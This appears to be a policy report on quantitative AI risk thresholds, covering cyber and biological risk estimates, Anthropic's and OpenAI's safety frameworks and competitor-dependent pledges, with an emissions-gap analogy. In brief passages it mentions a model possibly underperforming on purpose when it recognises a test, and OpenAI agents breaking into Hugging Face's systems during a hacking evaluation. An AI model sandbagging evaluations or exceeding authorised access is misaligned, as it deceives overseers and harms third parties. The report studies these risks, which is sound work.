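Estimating the effect of future models is harder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. The best AI systems at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of them. Nine experts gave estimates for one kind of attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the test tasks became harder. The estimates are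 therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a threshold is most likely to apply to.

Because a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, the researchers also used language models as simulated experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities and were more certain of their answers. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack, so the results for the other eight may be too low. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

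The method also makes simplifications that mostly understate the risk. It doesn't connect the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. If attacks in the worked example rose in proportion to the success rate, the company would use up its share at a success rate of about 2.8% instead of 4%. The simulation includes uncertainty about average damage but not the full spread of outcomes, so it probably underestimates risk where a few disasters account for most of the harm. Murray and colleagues would model those disasters separately.

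A developer must also allow for scenarios it has not modelled. If its scenarios cover only half of the damage its model could add, they can account for only 1 billion dollars of its 2 billion dollar share, and the threshold drops from 4% to 3%.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the cyber study used Cybench as one of its two indicators. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because the best models scored about 93%, which left little room to tell them apart. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts the methodology and the cyber study among the few publications that form the field's foundation, so these weaknesses are likely to recur in other people's estimates.

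### What the method gives for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to apply this approach to thresholds that companies use. They wanted a common measure for comparing companies, not a way to divide a collective limit, but a regulator would need the same calculation for either purpose. For each kind of attack, they compare expected harm with and without AI:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

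They add up the results and multiply the total by a number that depends on who can use the model. The figures below are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm (billions of dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | 135.8 |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | 67.9 |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
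| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

Two of the multipliers are ranges because they depend on the attacker. Vetting stops amateurs more easily than governments, which can pose as legitimate customers. The researchers assume that safety filters, by contrast, reduce harm from the most skilled attackers slightly more than harm from less skilled ones.

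Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cyber damage without AI totals $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines global spending on cybersecurity with losses from British and American victim surveys, scaled up to the whole world. It excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims never report.

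They divide the 500 billion among ten kinds of attack. One of these is the theft of login details through fake messages, with 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and 10,000 dollars of harm per success. They assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones succeed:

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × 10,000 dollars = 19.2 billion dollars a year

Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, as they say repeatedly. They chose how to divide the 500 billion, how many attacks AI adds, how much harm each successful attack causes, and every access multiplier. Only the world total and the model's test results come from elsewhere. The researchers did not run the Monte Carlo simulation that Murray and colleagues recommend, so the results are single figures without ranges.

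Some of these assumptions greatly affect the estimated harm. The login calculation counts only the extra attempts, which assumes that the criminals behind the original 80 million got no help from AI. If they also succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The same change to all six common kinds of attack would raise the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

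Other assumptions raise the total. For attacks on large companies, the researchers use a success rate of 60%, because the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage instead gives 8.4%, and they do not resolve this sevenfold difference. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, which they acknowledge is least realistic for simple, high-volume attacks. Those attacks make up about 73% of the total.

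Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim about the amounts, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. The claim holds with the lowest world total, which gives $13.6 billion, and it holds if defenders neutralise all the extra harm from simple attacks, which leaves about $18 billion. But it can fail if several assumptions are wrong together. If simple attacks are neutralised, the success rate against large companies is 8.4%, and the lowest world total is used, the added harm is about $0.6 billion.

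The $1 billion figure is a loose benchmark because it comes from California's SB 53, where it describes damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

For a developer with a share of 2 billion dollars, the central estimate means that safeguards must cut harmful use of a model like Mythos Preview to 2.9% of its level under public access:

2 billion ÷ 67.9 billion = 0.029

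The answer runs from about 1.5% to 15% across the range for the world total. In Anterola and colleagues' table, vetting customers cuts the harm to about 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so the developer would comply easily. But nobody has measured how well vetting works, and they call their multipliers targets for an audit. If the same multiplier applied to the earlier worked example, the developer would stay within its share even if all 100,000 attacks succeeded. An error in the multiplier could therefore make the capability threshold irrelevant.

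### The proposed cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues recommend a simpler threshold, a floor that would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. The test would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Models get up to 59% further when testers raise the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, so a model that fails the test might still succeed for a criminal who uses more computing power.

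No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold at the time, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no formal requirement. The proposed floor would have applied to both models.

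Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't trigger the rule. But the statistical method they name, Clopper–Pearson, puts the lower end above zero after any success, so one completion in ten attempts would still trigger it. A model can also avoid triggering the rule by chance. If it completes the attack 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing fifty. The number of attempts therefore matters more than the interval.

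The floor is a weaker example of deriving a threshold from risk. The researchers estimate that a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion of harm a year if the public had access to it, because it would help with simple crimes. A regulator who wanted to keep the added harm below $1 or $2 billion a year would need a much stricter threshold and would have to test the skills that simple crimes require. Anterola and colleagues say openly that they justify the floor by the jump from no completions to some, and that it would stand even if the damage estimates changed. That is a reasonable way to choose a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a developer below the floor is within any particular limit.

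They also propose higher floors for models that can find serious software flaws by themselves or break into well-defended targets. They expect these higher floors to be the main policy question because the best models have already passed the lowest one.

### Why there is no biological floor yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same equation with deaths and injuries instead of dollars, but conclude that they can't set a defensible threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have a lower threshold for models that help people with limited expertise or resources to cause serious harm, so the companies' wording isn't the obstacle.

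One obstacle is that experts have no baseline for sophisticated biological attacks. Insurers, police and security firms record cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that their modern success rate is effectively zero. Experts have to imagine how often a hypothetical group would succeed, and they cannot check their estimates against later data.

There is also no suitable test. Anterola and colleagues want one that the best models can't already pass, that several companies accept and that covers the whole process from planning to release. Models already score close to the maximum on some written tests of planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge they score about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts, but this covers only part of the process. Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering all of it. Participants' plans scored 1.82 times as high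 with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the doubling that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful, but the trials were small and a model may deliberately underperform if it recognises a test, so the apparent decline may mean little.

The researchers do describe what a floor might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the overall chance of success rose enough in the more pessimistic simulations, for example if it at least doubled. Most of the improvement would have to come from the physical stages, such as obtaining and preparing the material, because these are currently the hardest.

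That last condition is debatable. Because the chances multiply, doubling the chance of success at the planning stage doubles the overall chance, however difficult the physical stages are. Suppose planning improves from 40% to 80% and the remaining stages together have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The overall chance then rises from 4 to 8 in 100,000. If one group tries each year and success would kill a million people, expected deaths rise from 40 to 80 a year. The physical barriers keep the risk small in absolute terms, but whether the increase is acceptable depends on the limit, and the floor doesn't refer to the limit.

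### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems that automate AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, before defences are ready, but they don't harm anyone in a single identifiable way. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold based on speed rather than expected harm. A model crosses it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

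They arrived at this by comparing companies' policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", while Anthropic's is roughly double the earlier rate over a year. If "several" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

To measure progress, the researchers use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They divide the gain between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compare the result with the company's earlier trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with a trend of 16.4:

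43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.7

Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, although progress was well above the trend. The result also shows that the proposal can miss a sustained acceleration. A company that progressed at 2.7 times the trend for a year would gain about 20 months of extra progress, well over the 12 months that both companies' thresholds imply, without reaching a factor of five. A rule that counted accumulated extra progress would catch both short bursts and longer accelerations.

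The measure is also backward-looking, since a model's score reflects the tools that existed before it. It can't distinguish progress caused by AI from progress caused by more computing power, though Anterola and colleagues reply that fast progress may call for extra precautions whatever its cause. For a developer that must stay within its share of a risk limit, the main limitation is that nobody has linked the factor of five to an amount of harm. The threshold comes from what companies have already accepted, and a government can't check it against a collective limit.

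### Whether the numbers are too precise

A critic could say that all these calculations present guesses as measurements. In the worked example, suppose the number of attacks and the harm per success could each be half or double the assumed 100,000 and $1 million. The developer would use up its share at a success rate of 2.5% if both were double, and at 10% if both were half. A rule that set the threshold at 4% would hide this fourfold range, which comes from uncertainty in only two of the inputs.

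Ziosi and colleagues share this concern. They find little guidance on how to express estimates of AI risk, and worry about "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A single danger may involve many scenarios that affect one another, and readers may not be able to tell from one number which of them matter.

The usual reply is that thresholds stated in words depend on the same guesses without showing them. Anthropic's biological thresholds, for instance, refer to models that "significantly help" people make weapons. As Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of these thresholds. It added that many models already give the significant help its higher threshold describes, if the wording is read literally, but that this reading doesn't match the danger it has in mind. Someone at the company still has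 to decide how much help is significant, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have decided differently.

Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who argue about whether a model is "dangerous" may agree on how much it helps with each attack and disagree only about how many criminals would use it. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise could fit almost any result.

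This last argument works only for large effects. World cyber damage may be between 100 billion and 1 trillion dollars a year, so no one could tell from the yearly total that a developer had exceeded a share of 2 billion. For biological attacks, there is nothing to compare the prediction with. Regulators would have to check the parts of the estimate instead, such as how often customer vetting fails or how many attempts at a simulated attack succeed.

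Murray and colleagues describe a rival method that sorts risks into bands, each spanning an order of magnitude. The bands reflect uncertainty better, but they are too wide to hold a developer to its share of a limit. If five developers split a limit of 10 billion dollars equally, each has a share of 2 billion. Each could cause 10 billion dollars of harm and still be in the band from 1 to 10 billion, so together they could cause 50 billion, five times the limit.

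The reply to the critic is therefore convincing for cyberattacks, as long as developers publish the range and the assumptions along with the number. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the number would be almost entirely expert opinion. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company could keep a threshold that seems too loose given the risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust that estimate, or if the capability brought large benefits.

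That flexibility makes sense for a company that sets its own limit. It is riskier when the threshold has to keep the company within its share, because the company can almost always find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate. A government could start from the cautious end of the range, 2.5% in the worked example, and relax the threshold when the company produces better data. This would sometimes hold back a harmless model, and how often to accept that is a political decision.

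## Building duties from what companies and states will pledge

No government has yet given a developer a share of a collective limit on AI risk, so companies that use capability thresholds have had to choose them another way. Most start from the dangers they can foresee and the safeguards they think they can build. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 are the closest thing they have to common instructions.

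### What the Seoul commitments ask for

Each company must choose its own thresholds for intolerable risks and explain how it will keep its models within them. It also promises not to develop or release a model if no safeguard would be enough. Companies do this in safety frameworks, which they revise as their models improve. These commitments are only the first step of the bottom-up method, because they contain no collective limit to compare the pledges against.

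States can make pledges too, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Since companies build the models, a state could mostly offer only to control how its companies behave. In the invented case with a limit of 12 billion dollars a year, a country home to companies A and B might add up their final offers of 3 billion and 4.5 billion dollars and pledge 7.5 billion. It could be confident of keeping that pledge only if it could hold both companies to their offers.

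### How a company picks a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how its members do this. They first select dangers that meet four conditions: a new model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm could be very large (tens of billions of dollars, for example), there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen too quickly to stop or be impossible to undo. Their frameworks therefore concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. They leave out most of the gradual social harms that Raman and colleagues wanted to include.

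Companies then work out how the harm would come about, which is called threat modelling. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask where a model would help the attacker. They may also start from what the model does well and ask who could misuse it. They use forecasts, workshops with specialists and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical attack step by step. The resulting scenario specifies the attacker, the tasks involved and the abilities the attacker would need from a model. It resembles the risk models of Murray and colleagues, but often without the numbers.

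The available tests also shape the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a compromise between compute, which is a poor guide to danger, and risk, which is hard to estimate. A company can at least test whether a model gives clear instructions for making a lethal virus. Most companies have not set the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues wanted capability thresholds to be based on.

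A second kind of threshold applies to safeguards. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the company asks whether its safeguards are good enough to continue training or release the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither phrase contains a number, so each company has to decide what is good enough when it already has a model it would like to sell.

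Companies can set quite different thresholds for similar dangers. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity roughly covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its Astra model might meet this threshold. A Google DeepMind cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, so applying it requires a risk model as well as a test. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons depends on how well a model can replace human experts.

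Anthropic has also revised the threshold it chose. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The company changed this wording in May 2026, a month after conceding that, read literally, it already covered many models. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for scarce expertise. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could design and release a weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have needed.

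Under the new wording, a model must provide more help to meet the threshold, but the damage can be smaller, since an event comparable to COVID-19 now counts. The new wording is more specific and probably closer to the danger Anthropic had in mind. But a threshold does not tightly bind a company that can rewrite it once its models seem to meet it, even if the rewrite is an improvement.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

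Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company promised that if a model reached certain abilities, it would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, or pause until it could. Anthropic (2026) says it defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely unspecified, hoping to define them when it knew more.

Anthropic applied the top-down method within a single company. It started from a level of risk it considered acceptable for its own models and derived its safeguards from that level, whatever other developers did.

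According to GovAI, a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, made this exception much wider. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections, but then required it to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

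Anthropic's own record of changes shows other promises becoming less exact. The October 2024 version used informal estimates instead of a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, and lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025, the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the one below. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third-level security had to stop, and put that level into effect the same month.

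Anthropic says it made these changes mainly because the science of testing was too immature for precise rules and some requirements did not match the danger. These reasons are plausible, and the revisions also added thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. But many of the changes, made well before the 2026 rewrite, left more to the company's judgement.

### What version 3 separates

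Since February 2026, the policy has paired each capability threshold with two lists of safeguards, one for Anthropic alone and one for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plans for guarding against new kinds of biological and chemical weapons differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. It plans to extend its existing protections to more of the ways people might use a model to develop such weapons, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends that the industry make even well-funded attackers unlikely to get round a model's safeguards reliably or to do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. That would probably require security strong enough to stop most hackers working for governments, which Anthropic had previously presented as something it would provide by itself.

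Anthropic has partly replaced the old promises with two new kinds of document. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, in which it estimates the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists public goals that it expects to meet but does not treat as hard commitments.

One of these goals was to develop an in-house method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" of reaching it by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company, by its own assessment, met the goal in October, almost three months early.

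### Duties that depend on competitors

Some of Anthropic's stronger duties apply only when its rivals are in a particular position. Two of these duties concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has pledged |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
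| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay if it has to |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

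These duties do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also do not apply when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, but says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

Suppose companies A, B and C all have highly capable models and all adopt the second duty. If only C lacks strong safeguards, it must catch up or delay, because all its competitors have them. If B and C both lack strong safeguards, neither has to act, because each has a competitor that also lacks them. In both cases A is free to relax its own safeguards, because at least one of its competitors lacks strong ones. The duty can therefore make a single lagging company catch up or delay, but it has no effect when two companies lag, and it doesn't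 bind a company that never adopted it.

Google made its pledge conditional before Anthropic did. The Frontier Model Forum quotes a clause under which Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google also described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said they would have much less social value if other developers didn't apply them. In its view, society is safe only if all the relevant developers provide similar protection. Anthropic's pledge is at least more exact, since it specifies what the company will do in each situation.

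### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, careless developers would set the pace. It also reports what it learned from trying to keep its earlier promises.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied its safeguards as a precaution, but it had no clear evidence to persuade others.

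The higher safety levels were also likely to be unattainable. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that no one can yet protect a model against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so will probably take help from national security agencies. If a government promised that help, the company might be able to make a stricter pledge.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 and had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, adds that if crossing a threshold obliges a company to pause, its staff are under pressure to conclude that no model has crossed it. He also thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Stopping models from helping with biological weapons was such a goal. It required new filters, exemptions for legitimate researchers and cooperation from business partners, and he believes that busy people in many departments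 did the work because the policy required it. He does not think the company could have protected its models from the best-funded states within about two years unless it paused, perhaps for years.

Karnofsky doesn't think a company would achieve much by pausing alone. He expects that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity and that the public would see the company as alarmist. He also thinks a company near the front of the race has more influence when it proposes that everyone slow down. He accepts that stopping alone could sometimes be right, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance.

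The argument about incentives is the strongest of these, because it would apply to any company with such a promise. The prediction about rivals is harder to assess, and it suits a company that wants to keep selling its models.

### What GovAI and other critics made of it

The two GovAI researchers who assessed version 3 disliked it at first but later viewed it more favourably. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying a release will attract much less attention. They were less troubled than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely.

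GovAI points out that the default has also changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. In principle both approaches can lead to the same result, but the company no longer has to justify doing less, because the burden is now on someone else to show that it should do more.

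The researchers also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or getting its board's approval before releasing the most capable models. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

Other critics are angrier, mostly about trust. One recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and says that if the promises had always depended on competitors, the company should have said so clearly. Karnofsky replies that he expected a new kind of policy to change a lot, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. The promise was never absolute, because a footnote made an exception for careless rivals. But GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

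Another critic objects to dividing developers into careful and careless ones. These labels depend on what developers do, so a careful company that speeds up to match a careless one may no longer be careful. This is a fair reply to the claim that a responsible developer must keep competing, unless the developer can show that it still does something better than its rivals at the same pace.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct, which includes the dropped promises. Calvin also complained that the company had written a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly choices, including strict filters on biology and the delayed release of its Mythos model.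 His examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but they don't contradict Calvin's point that it no longer promises to do so.

GovAI argued in early 2026 that a company that blames collective action problems should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In the autumn, Amodei called on all leading developers to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation.

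### The research threshold in November 2026

Version 3 faced a serious test in late 2026, over the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic first set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Since the July revision, it no longer depends on what one model can do. One way to meet it is for the company to see or expect twice the normal rate of progress, and to find it plausible that automation explains much of the increase and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

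Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the threat from automated research. The company gave the evaluation organisation METR a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

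According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's wider investigation put the rate of progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The required factor of two lies inside that interval, so even with a numerical threshold there was again a zone of ambiguity, and the measurement alone could not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

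Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

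Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold requires ambitious research into security, full records of important AI development work, and reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. It doesn't clearly require a delay. The first competitor-dependent duty would require one only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon reach the same point. Such evidence seems unlikely, since OpenAI reports strong progress towards an automated researcher. Before version 3, Anthropic would have had to put stronger safeguards in place or pause.

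The episode gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. A company that had promised to pause would have had a strong reason not to make such a statement just before selling shares. But companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks anyway, and METR had raised the possibility first. Removing the penalty may have made Anthropic more candid, but the company still did not decide quickly.

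Anthropic may soon revise the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that the company is considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops its most advanced models. Anthropic doesn't currently expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI began to revise its Preparedness Framework after an accident. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The next month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs.

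According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. It also now favours training its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal use in which a model can operate tools. It has paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it can meet the company's safety standards.

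These pauses are some evidence against the view that a company in a race will not stop alone, since OpenAI paused while its rivals carried on. But it did so after a serious incident, and weeks of delay are much easier to accept than the years Karnofsky had in mind. Companies may therefore be willing to pledge short pauses after specified events, even if they will not promise to stop for as long as the risk is too high.

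### The case for starting from pledges

Companies and states can make pledges before anyone agrees on a limit, how to divide it or how to estimate risk. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also built filters much like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. A government that had waited for a defensible biological threshold would still not have one, since Anterola and colleagues could not set one in 2026.

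Amodei calls this spread of good practice a "race to the top", and thinks competition for staff encourages it. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the tactic but considers Anthropic's idea of the top badly inadequate, and objects that a company racing to build powerful AI also encourages others to race.

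Developers also know things that a regulator would struggle to find out, such as which safeguards slow a model down, which block honest researchers by mistake, and which exist only on paper. A company can show that a safeguard is affordable by trying it. Karnofsky has found that officials are much more willing to require what some developers already do, and several laws now require some kind of safety framework.

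The strongest argument is that a modest promise can do more good than a strict one that the company breaks. Suppose a developer would cause 5 billion dollars of expected harm a year if it ignored its duties. It would certainly keep a pledge of 3 billion, but it might not keep a stricter duty of 2 billion. If it has a two in three chance of complying with the stricter duty, and otherwise ignores it, the average harm is the same as under the pledge:

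2/3 × 2 billion + 1/3 × 5 billion = 3 billion dollars a year

The stricter duty does better only if compliance is more likely than that. A broken promise may also make people doubt the next one. GovAI reasons similarly about the pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception while arguing that its models added little risk, or dropped it openly. Its researchers preferred the last option, along with more public reporting.

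The calculation assumes that 3 billion dollars is the best the developer would reliably do. If it would also have kept a pledge of 2.5 billion, the looser pledge costs the public 500 million dollars a year without any benefit. Karnofsky's standard of ambitious but achievable goals is meant to prevent this, but the company decides what it can achieve. Anthropic's early success with its jailbreak goal could mean that its researchers did excellent work or that the goal was too easy. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the company could have done with more money and time.

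## Checking whether the pledges add up to the limit

Even if every developer pledges as much as it can, the pledges together may allow more harm than society will accept. A gap assessment checks this by converting the pledges to one unit, adding them up and comparing the sum with the limit. Suppose five developers each pledge to keep their expected harm from cyberattacks to 3 billion dollars a year, and the government's limit is 10 billion dollars. If criminals don't switch between models, the pledges exceed the limit by 5 billion:

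5 × 3 billion − 10 billion = 5 billion dollars a year

The pledges are easy to add up because they are already in dollars. Climate researchers add up national pledges every year, but for AI nobody has gone further than the conversion step.

### How the United Nations measures the climate gap

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which measures emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit counts methane and other gases according to how much they warm the planet.

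Some pledges need converting before anyone can add them. India, for example, promises to reduce its emissions relative to the size of its economy. If a country cuts emissions per unit of output by 30% while its economy doubles, its emissions rise by 40%:

0.7 × 2 = 1.4

Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that India will probably meet its 2030 target even though its total emissions are likely to rise.

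UNEP then calculates several emissions totals, described in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). One assumes that countries only continue their current policies, another that they keep their unconditional pledges, and a third that they also keep the pledges that depend on outside support. The most optimistic total also includes promises to reach net-zero emissions. UNEP compares these totals with the emissions that would probably keep warming within 1.5°C or 2°C.

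With several totals, UNEP can separate weak pledges from broken ones. In the AI example, suppose three developers are on course to keep their pledges of 3 billion dollars each and the other two are heading for 4 billion each. The total would be 17 billion, 7 billion over the limit. Of that excess, 5 billion would come from weak pledges and 2 billion from developers exceeding their pledges.

The latest report came out on 21 October 2026. According to Mail & Guardian, the world emitted about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. If countries fully carry out their latest pledges, emissions will fall by 11% to 15% by 2035. They would have to fall by 45% to follow the lowest path that UNEP now considers possible. On that path, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and returns to about 1.5°C by 2100. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges lead to 2.6°C.

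Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of UNEP's text, reports that in 2035 the pledges would leave emissions 16 billion tonnes above the path that returns to 1.5°C and 6 billion tonnes above a path that stays below 2°C.

The gap can shrink without anyone cutting emissions. UNEP put it at 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion against the 1.5°C path that UNEP used a year earlier. UNEP had good reason to replace the old path, which assumed that deep cuts began in 2020, and it published both figures, so readers can see that the change of path lowered the gap by 9 billion tonnes. The gap between pledges and current policies also seemed to narrow, largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP removed its pledge from the total.

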